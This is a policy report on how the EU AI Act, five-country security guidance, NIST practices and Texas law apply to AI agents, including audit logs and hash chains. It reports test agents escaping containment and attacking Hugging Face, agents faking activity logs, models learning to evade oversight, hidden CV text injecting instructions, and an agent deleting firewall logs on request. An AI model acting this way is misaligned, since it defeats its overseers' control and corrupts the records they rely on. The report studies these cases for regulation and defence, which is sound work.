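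Under the July amendments, the original developer must help by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the developer's terms could leave the furniture company with all the duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. Nannini and colleagues advise developers of general-purpose agents either to exclude such uses by contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest rules customers might foreseeably trigger.

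### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules but left most of the others unchanged (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful practices; a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the July amendments weakened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
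| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people who did not consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
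| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies need the standards because much of the Act is written in general terms. A developer that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the developer has to argue that it complies based on phrases such as "appropriate to the intended purpose".

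Some agents may avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. If a system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that sells one copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029, and neither the developer nor its customers will have the new duties. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but private employers keep it.

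The exemption suits products that stay the same for years, but most agents change more often. Replacing an agent's underlying model would probably count as a significant change. Adding a tool or rewriting the prompt might not, although either can alter what the agent does. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release a product early and then avoid improving it.

### Automatic logs

Suppose the furniture company buys a purpose-built recruitment agent in 2028. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and significant changes to the system, and to monitor it in use.

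The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for recruitment agents. If a recruitment agent searched applicants' social media without permission, a log containing only final scores would not reveal it. There is therefore a good argument that the developer must also record the agent's tool use, though the developer could reply that the Act requires only a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose.

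Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, also only for logs they control. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the furniture company may hold no logs unless its contract provides for them.

Six months is also much shorter than the three years Colorado requires for records of automated decisions. If the company rejects an applicant in January and she sues in September, the logs may be gone. She could argue that the company should have kept them longer, because the Act requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose and six months is only the minimum. But data protection law bars the company from keeping personal data longer than it needs.

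### Oversight by design and by competent people

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine too much;
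- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The stop button rule would be fairly simple to apply to a scoring program, but agents complicate it. Suppose the recruitment agent is emailing 280 rejections and the overseer stops it after 90 because she has seen a mistake in the ranking. The other 190 emails stay unsent, but she can't take back the first 90, and the agent may already have marked all 280 applicants as rejected in the company's database. A safe state would presumably require records that match what happened.

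Nannini and colleagues argue that a person needs to approve an irreversible action in advance if reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. To limit delays, they suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the approval. The recruitment agent could schedule the 20 interviews while the rejections wait for the overseer's approval.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's duties. The furniture company must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. Before using the agent, it must inform workers' representatives and affected staff, and it must tell applicants that it uses the agent to help decide about them. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and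 inform the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. For banks, following the governance rules in EU financial law counts as fulfilling the general duty to monitor.

Under the Act, one person could oversee thousands of rankings without approving each one, as long as the oversight suits the risks and the agent's autonomy. The Act requires individual approval only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

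McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is or how to do the job. The complaint is partly fair, because the Act lists qualities this person needs but sets no workload or minimum time for a review. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, suggests what a company could show an inspector: a named reviewer, the decisions the reviewer can make, the events that require the reviewer to step in and the people the reviewer must alert.

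*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance on AI between developers and deployers. Developers must help overseers stay aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. That is a modest duty, because a recruiter who knows that people trust machines too much can still approve a bad ranking when tired.

### Fines and the AI Office

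A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide*. Breaches of the transparency rules carry the same maximum. The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide*.

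For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. The July amendments extended this concession to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices. If the furniture company has a turnover of €60 million, its maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 falls from €15 million to €1.8 million.

National authorities will supervise most deployers, but the AI Office generally supervises an agent when the same company develops both the agent and its model. For example, the AI Office would probably supervise a personal agent such as Meta's Muse if Meta built it on its own model and offered it in the EU. A national authority would supervise a recruitment agent built on a model bought from another company.

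The July amendments let the AI Office inspect business premises, copy records, order access to an AI system and require a company to preserve data. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding, much as the FTC does with a consent order. If the company ignores a binding commitment, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. Such a commitment is one way a developer could become legally bound to monitor an agent that is not high-risk.

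### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what companies use them for. The table gives a selection of the laws they identify.

| Category | Example of an action | Position under the AI Act | Other EU law that may apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | Pays a refund | Transparency; high-risk if part of credit or certain insurance decisions | Data protection |
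| Recruitment | Ranks applicants | High-risk | Data protection, including limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes and deploys software | Transparency | Cybersecurity rules for digital products |
| Finance and accounting | Checks an invoice and triggers payment | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness | Data protection; investment rules if it gives investment advice |
| Sales and marketing | Writes to potential customers | Transparency, including marking of generated content | Data protection; confidentiality of communications |
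| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency | Copyright |
| IT operations | Restarts or repairs a service | High-risk if it manages critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity rules for essential services |
| Health care | Suggests a diagnosis | High-risk if it is a medical device | Medical device law; rules on health data |
| Personal assistant | Reads email and books travel | Transparency | Data protection; confidentiality of communications |

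The table is based on what an agent does to the outside world, not on how it works internally. A company lists each action the agent takes, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then checks which laws each entry triggers. For the furniture company, "pays for train tickets" and "ranks applicants" would be separate entries with very different legal consequences. This is a sensible way to apply the Act, but the list goes out of date as soon as a manager gives the agent a new kind of task.

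The table also shows how much the high-risk rules leave out. If the kettle shop used its refund agent in Germany, the AI Act would require it to tell customers they were dealing with AI, but not to keep a log or assign an overseer. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover agents sold purely as software. The EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can cover them, but it is designed to keep intruders out. So for many ordinary agents, no EU product law requires the developer to show in advance that normal use won't harm people.

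### Evasion, changing behaviour and long chains

Nannini and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can keep an agent under control. A model may learn to evade oversight from examples in its training text, or from training that rewarded results it reached by evasion. They therefore want limits outside the model, so that an agent that summarises email, for example, is technically unable to send or delete messages. OpenAI's account of the July attack supports their point about training.

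Changes in behaviour are harder to fit into the Act. A developer must assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Choosing among tools that the developer has already tested does not count as a substantial modification of the recruitment agent, but the agent may need a new assessment if it keeps training on the company's decisions.

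The hardest case is gradual drift. Suppose the agent keeps records of past sessions, and these show that the head of personnel usually rejects applicants with career gaps. Over six months, the agent starts ranking such applicants lower, although nobody has changed the software or told it to. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment.

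The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Article 12 gives this view some support because it requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, but no court has endorsed the view. The paper presents its conclusion as current law, but it was written in April, before the EU postponed the rules to December 2027.

Nannini and colleagues are also concerned that an agent's actions often affect people who never chose to use it. One agent may email a hotel receptionist, and another may change a customer's account without communicating with the customer. They would extend transparency to everyone whose rights or interests an agent affects. That would be useful, but it goes beyond the Act's disclosure rule, which protects people who interact directly with the system. A customer whose account is changed without notice may have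 to rely on data protection law.

Developers currently disclose little. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than a fifth of developers published formal safety policies and fewer than a tenth reported outside safety evaluations. For high-risk systems, the Act will require written agreements under which suppliers of models and tools give the system's provider the information it needs. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching this requirement.

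### What data protection law already requires

The postponement did not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whenever an agent handles personal data. A company must have a lawful basis for using the data, limit the use to specific purposes and assess high-risk uses in advance.

The GDPR already restricts some automated decisions, a year before the AI Act's recruitment rules begin. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when a person explicitly consents, but she can still challenge the decision, much as in Britain. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The furniture company may therefore already have a problem under the GDPR if its staff simply accept the agent's ranking.

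Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a company that decides why and how an agent uses personal data stays responsible for that use, however independently the agent acts. The AEPD also treats an agent's memory as a serious risk. The company should keep memories from different users and tasks apart, set strict limits on how long it keeps them, and be able to erase a person's data on request. If the office agent learned from the head of personnel's email that an employee was ill, it should not use that information when another manager asks who should get a promotion.

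The AEPD also recommends a "rule of 2", an idea from computer security. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The rule guards against attackers who hide instructions in a document or web page. For example, a job applicant could add invisible text to a CV telling the agent to rank him first, or to email him the other applicants' files.

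The travel task probably combines all three as well, since the agent reads unfamiliar websites, has the manager's card and passport details, and spends money. The agent belongs to the least regulated group under the AI Act, but it needs a person involved under the AEPD's test. The manager could meet the test by letting the agent choose the train and then paying for it herself.

The GDPR requires suitable security but does not include the rule of 2, so a company may protect people's data in another way. A company that let an agent combine all three unsupervised would still have to explain why it thought this was safe. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

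### The dispute over models still in testing

After test agents escaped at OpenAI and other developers in 2026, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's view that the developer of an advanced model must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Since August, the AI Office has also been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

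Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. There are good grounds for doubt in the text, since Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

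An escape from a sealed test fits neither category well. The Act's definition of real-world testing covers deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI was not running such a trial on Hugging Face.

The Commission's argument is stronger for a model sold in the EU, because the Commission can then ask how the developer tested and secured it at every stage. The argument is weaker for a model that is never sold, such as the internal research model that drove the July attack, because the AI Office has no product to withdraw from the market. California's law is clearer about internal use, since it expressly requires large developers to manage the risks.

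The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an earlier incident, in which the company's models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The acknowledgment suggests that the Commission thinks the Act can apply to incidents during testing. OpenAI's failure to report also shows that a reporting duty may not give regulators the warning they need.

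Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are adequate but that the AI Office needs more political support, money and expertise. The July amendments promise the office "adequate resources" but don't specify a sum. Benifei also describes the power to restrict or recall dangerous models as covering those "placed on the EU market", so his answer does not resolve Gori's doubt.

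Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, worries that a developer could announce that it has shut down the model and is using another. He would rather examine whether companies keep their promises under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to reassessing risks after serious incidents. Pandit also suggests that regulators could require developers to restrict models' internet access until they fix a safety problem. Such a restriction is closer than a recall to what would have prevented the July attack.

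So far, the Commission has sent formal requests for information about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It does not appear to have fined OpenAI over the missing report. OpenAI could challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which might then have to decide how far the Act covers a model in testing.

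## Official guidance written for agents, and how advice gains legal force

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties do not begin until December 2027, and the most detailed official instructions for overseeing agents are still only advice. Cyber security agencies from five countries published one of the most complete sets on 30 April 2026. No authority can fine a firm just for ignoring it. But such advice can become binding when a statute, contract or settlement refers to it, and judges and examiners can use it to assess a firm's conduct.

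### The five-country guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the American National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it in the United States on 1 May.

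The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks is stricter than the AI Act, which allows agents to rank job applicants or assess borrowers if the firms involved meet the Act's conditions.

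In one scenario the agencies warn about, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action appears under the identity of a trusted agent.

The agencies' first remedy is to limit permissions. An agent should have only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the task ends, and it should not be able to extend its own access. Systems should check the agent's authority at every request. For example, a shop's refund agent might be allowed to refund only the card that paid for the order. If a fraudster persuaded the agent to refund a different card, the payment system would reject the request.

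A technical limit like this is safer than an instruction to the agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT team asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has permission to change files across the system.

Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a register, and other systems should reject any unlisted agent. If a clerk instead lends the refund agent her password, nobody can later tell its refunds from hers. *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents. Customers' personal agents are harder to identify, because the shop does not control them and may mistake one for a human.

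### Phased deployment, monitoring and approval

The agencies recommend giving an agent little autonomy at first, adding more as the evidence improves, and withdrawing autonomy after failures. The shop might have its agent draft refunds for a month, then pay claims up to £20, and later up to £50. The agencies don't specify what error rate would justify each step, so the shop would have to choose one, preferably before it sees the results.

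ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes and tool calls as well as its inputs and outputs. Industry respondents had told Britain's DRCF that this is hard, and the ACSC and its partners partly agree, acknowledging that the logs can be enormous and repetitive and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend combining automated detection with human review, but do not say how much of this a small business needs.

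A person should approve any action that has a high impact or would be hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed them.

Advice on high-impact actions is useful even to firms told to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because an agent can take a harmful action while doing a harmless job, as the update agent did. NIST and the DRCF both warn that approval requests can cause consent fatigue, so the shop would do better to require approval for unusual refunds than for all of them.

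### Singapore's framework and the American initiative

Singapore had published its guidance three months earlier. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced the framework on 22 January. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), lists its four parts:

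- assessing and limiting risks in advance;
- making people meaningfully accountable;
- applying technical controls and processes;
- enabling users to act responsibly.

Most of this overlaps with the five-country guidance. The part on users has no close counterpart there, because the cyber security agencies wrote mainly for the organisations that build, sell and run agents. Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

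The United States has taken a slower route through technical standards. In February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST wants agents to be secure, but it also wants businesses to adopt them and American firms to lead the market. The guidelines it produces will be voluntary, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

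By December, NIST had published more questions and drafts than finished guidance. Its cyber security centre, the NCCoE, first published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking, for example, what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to revoke its keys. According to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE has since released a summary of the replies and an online collection of resources, and is still taking comments. In October, NIST staff published a blog post on principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

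Two broader drafts are also open for debate or soon will be. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that many American firms use.

### The October advice on escaped agents

In October, NIST published its most concrete advice on agents jointly with the NSA and CISA, separately from the identity project. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test powerful agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. ("Super intelligence" is again the US government's term for ordinary AI.) The agencies recommend, for instance, restricting agents to a short list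 of approved network addresses and confirming that containment works before restarting the agents.

They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not anyone is hurt or an outside company is affected. They define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

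These definitions would cover much of what happened inside OpenAI in May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. The agencies also advise developers to notify the government, but their document does not require it. New York's regulator could use the agencies' definitions if it decides to require reports of more escapes.

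### Texas's defence for firms that find their own violations

Texas has already written guidance into a statute. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to incite people to harm themselves. The attorney general enforces it, and a violation that a firm cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

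Under the Act, following a recognised risk framework gives a firm a defence only if the firm also discovered the violation itself. It can do so through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the Risk Management Framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

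Suppose a Texas property company uses an AI agent to answer people looking for flats, and a regional manager tells the agent to discourage applicants from a particular country. The company has a defence if it follows NIST's profile and an internal review uncovers the instruction. It probably loses that defence if a newspaper uncovers the instruction first, however closely it followed the profile.

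The Act therefore rewards firms for looking for problems. But NIST wrote the profile in 2024, before agents were common in business, so a firm might qualify without adopting any safeguard designed for agents. A new edition of the profile could fix this without a vote in the Texas legislature, because the Act refers to the most recent version. Singapore's framework might count as an internationally recognised alternative. The five-country guidance is less likely to, because it covers only security, not the full range of AI risks.

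The defence also applies only to this Act. It would not help a shop whose refund agent misstates customers' rights, because the state would sue under its older Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

California and New York laws instead require large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer promises in its framework to follow the October practices and then does not, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

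### Contracts, settlements, judges and examiners

Contracts can make advice binding without a new law. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 recommends ways to protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and US defence contracts commonly require contractors to follow it. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the figure. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

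That case did not involve agents, but a public hospital buying a booking agent could use the same method. The hospital would have to turn the five-country guidance into precise contract terms, such as a requirement that every agent have its own identity and credentials that expire within an hour. A clause requiring the supplier to "follow the guidance" would invite disputes, because the agencies list more than 100 recommended practices and often leave the details open.

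A settlement can also incorporate advice. The student lender Earnest promised Massachusetts that its AI governance would reflect "applicable guidance and best practices". If Earnest started using an agent to process loans, the state could argue that the five-country guidance applied to the company. Earnest might reply that the guidance doesn't apply because it is about security and the settlement is about fair lending.

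Judges can use advice to decide how a careful person would have behaved. In *Froom v Butcher*, decided in 1975, England's Court of Appeal reduced an injured driver's compensation by about a fifth because he had not worn a seat belt. Wearing one was not yet compulsory, but the official Highway Code advised it, and the court took that advice into account. A company harmed by someone else's agent could point to the five-country guidance as evidence that the owner should have limited the agent's permissions.

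The agencies' disclaimer would not prevent this. The agencies state that the guidance is not legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses caused by relying on it, which protects them but not the firms that read it. The guidance lists more than 100 practices, so a claimant will almost always find one that the firm skipped. The firm should be able to answer that the practice was unnecessary for its agent or would not have prevented the harm.

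Examiners can use advice before anything goes wrong. The OCC's November framework for bank examiners sets no binding standards, but an examiner can ask a bank how it would suspend its loan agent. If the answer reveals an unsafe practice, the OCC can act under existing banking law.

### Speed and detail against enforcement

Authorities can issue advice much faster than they can legislate. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their recommended practices in October, less than three months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Singapore revised its framework after four months. The EU's high-risk rules, agreed in 2024, have still not taken effect.

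Advice can also be more specific than law, because a mistake in it does less damage. The AI Act requires a recruitment agent to have a stop button or similar procedure. The five-country guidance covers expiring credentials, separate logs and the order in which to expand an agent's powers. ASD's ACSC and its partners admit that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. If a legislature had in April required human approval for every payment by an agent, firms would have had to keep asking for it even after NIST warned in August that too many requests make approval meaningless.

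The main objection is that injured people cannot enforce advice. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might learn sooner whose agents had attacked it. But it would still need another law to claim compensation.

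Making the advice binding would not necessarily solve this problem. New York's law on frontier developers gives victims no right to sue, and Colorado leaves enforcement of its duties on automated decisions to the attorney general. A legislature that wants to help victims has to give them a right to sue as well as make the recommendations binding.

A stronger argument for binding rules is that people and companies follow advice unevenly. Security experts have told people not to share passwords for decades, yet NIST finds them giving their credentials to agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents it covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about ten weeks after the five-country guidance recommended testing agents in isolated environments and monitoring their communications.

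Small firms have a further difficulty because they usually buy their agents and cannot redesign them. The kettle shop can ask its supplier for an agent with its own identity and narrow permissions, but one small customer is unlikely to change the product. A government department has a better chance if it makes these features a condition of a large contract, and the supplier may then offer them to the shop too.

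## Audit logs: what firms record and what the records can prove

The kettle shop can also ask its supplier for a log of the refund agent's actions. Investigators will want that log early, since FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and others trust audit trails. How much the log proves depends on which details it contains and who recorded them.

### One entry for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent still applies the old 30-day limit over Christmas. On 6 January it refuses a claim for a £40 kettle delivered on 28 November, 39 days earlier. A full log entry for the refusal might look like this:

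| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting for | The shop, dealing with customer 20417 | Whose agent was it, and whom did it affect? |
| Instruction | "My kettle arrived broken. Can I have a refund?" | What did somebody ask for? |
| Permissions | Close claims; refund up to £50 to the original card; granted by the returns manager on 1 October | Was the agent allowed to do this, and who allowed it? |
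| Model and prompt version | Model 4.1, prompt 17 | Which system made the decision, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Data read | Order 88120; returns policy, version 6 | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool called | Close claim, order 88120, reason "over 30 days" | What exactly did it do? |
| Result | Claim closed, refusal emailed | Did the action take effect? |
| Human approval | None | Did a person agree to it? |
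| Time and reference | 6 January, 10:02:14; claim C-5531 | When did it happen, and which other records concern the same claim? |

The policy version is the most useful detail here. Version 6 has the old 30-day limit, so the investigator can ask who should have replaced it.

*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, proposes a shorter minimum. Its seven items include the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision to allow it and the time, but not the prompt version or the data read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the September version of the draft also omits details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent made an authorised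 refund at 10:02, without showing that it sent £400 to a stranger's card.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the agent wrote it. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and the same record always gives the same code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the record and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

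Here h(i) is the code for entry i and H is the hash function. A toy version of the chain starts from the code 10. Each new code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the amount the agent paid in pounds, and dividing by 97.

| Entry | Amount paid | Calculation | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £40 | 7 × 10 + 40 = 110 | 13 |
| 2 | £0 (refused) | 7 × 13 + 0 = 91 | 91 |
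| 3 | £25 | 7 × 91 + 25 = 662 | 80 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the refusal and changes entry 2 to £40. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 131, which leaves a remainder of 34, but the stored code is 91. If the employee replaces the 91 with 34, the code for entry 3 should then be 69, but the log has 80. The employee would have to change that code too, and so on down the log.

The toy function would be useless in practice because a £97 payment gives entry 2 the same code as a refusal. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code.

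Even a real hash chain has two large gaps. The employee can also change the last code to 69, which makes the whole chain consistent again. A full rewrite by someone with enough access is undetectable unless somebody outside that person's control has a copy of the original final code, 80. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a working log of this kind, lets operators store the latest code in an outside system that does not allow edits. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that the problem remains if the same operator runs both the log and the supposedly independent store.

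The other gap is that the checks can't detect an event that never entered the log. If the agent closes a fourth claim and writes nothing, the chain ends at 80 and passes every check. Outside copies of the codes don't help, because the missing event has no code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that anchors its codes on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

A hash chain also protects entries that were false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries.

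### A second record

Firms can detect altered logs by comparing them with a record that neither the agent nor its software writes. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the software and the model. In one test, comparing the log with this ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

Careful reading did much worse in another test, in which the researchers made one change to each of 115 records. The AI model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

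The kettle shop's payment processor already keeps a second record of its refunds. If the processor lists 415 refunds for January and the agent's log has 412, somebody needs to explain the three extra payments. The shop should also look for refunds that appear only in the log, since they may never have reached the customer.

Refusals are harder to check because no money moves. The shop could have its website number each claim before passing it to the agent. If customers filed 900 claims and the log has decisions on 870, the shop knows 30 are missing and can find out which. Checking refusals matters for consumer law because the violations are usually wrongful refusals.

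Approvals also need a second record. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that grants permissions has no approval. The log proves only that the agent's own software recorded a click from somebody's account. Kasselman similarly proposes that an on-screen confirmation should not count as authorisation unless the permissions server issues a matching grant. The shop could follow this approach by having managers approve large refunds in the payment system, which would record the amount and the card.

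Disproving a claim about an agent is much easier than proving one. If a shop claims that a manager approves every refund over £50, a single £80 refund with no recorded approval disproves the claim, provided the approval records are complete. To support the claim, the shop has to account for every refund over £50. If it has lost a day's approval records, Zhao would call the claim undecidable for that day's refunds and treat the lost records as a separate failing.

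The legal effect of missing records may depend on whether an order requires them. A state suing under consumer law normally has to prove the violation, so missing records can hurt its case. But if a consent order requires the shop to keep records of approvals, losing them is itself a breach.

### What agent software records by default

Many firms depend on whatever records their agent software saves. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the framework could only add to, but the framework itself wrote the entries. The other 13 had no such log.

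A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company also found that no framework passed, and agreed on 15 of the 16 individual verdicts. Human reviewers checked a sample of the study's other findings but not this one.

The study also found a fault that nobody had planted in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all the tests, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

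These results describe software, and a firm's actual logging may differ. A bank may add logging to a framework that has very little, and a shop may switch off logging that its supplier provides. The tests also used programming tasks, so the 33 in 365 is not an estimate for refund agents. But if a firm relies on the default log, an outsider may not be able to verify it.

### Logging standards

Two formal standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart prEN 18229-1, were close to completion by the end of September 2026. The European standard is meant to help developers meet the AI Act's logging rules. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European standard was in public consultation. Zhao lists the European standard as under approval in September.

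VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation from a German technical association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft calls for log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It emphasizes errors, including what failed, whether the system tried again and whether it passed the problem to a person. It does not prescribe a fixed format, which suits a standard that covers both medical scanners and recruitment agents. Without one, though, two firms could follow the standard and produce logs that an investigator can't easily compare.

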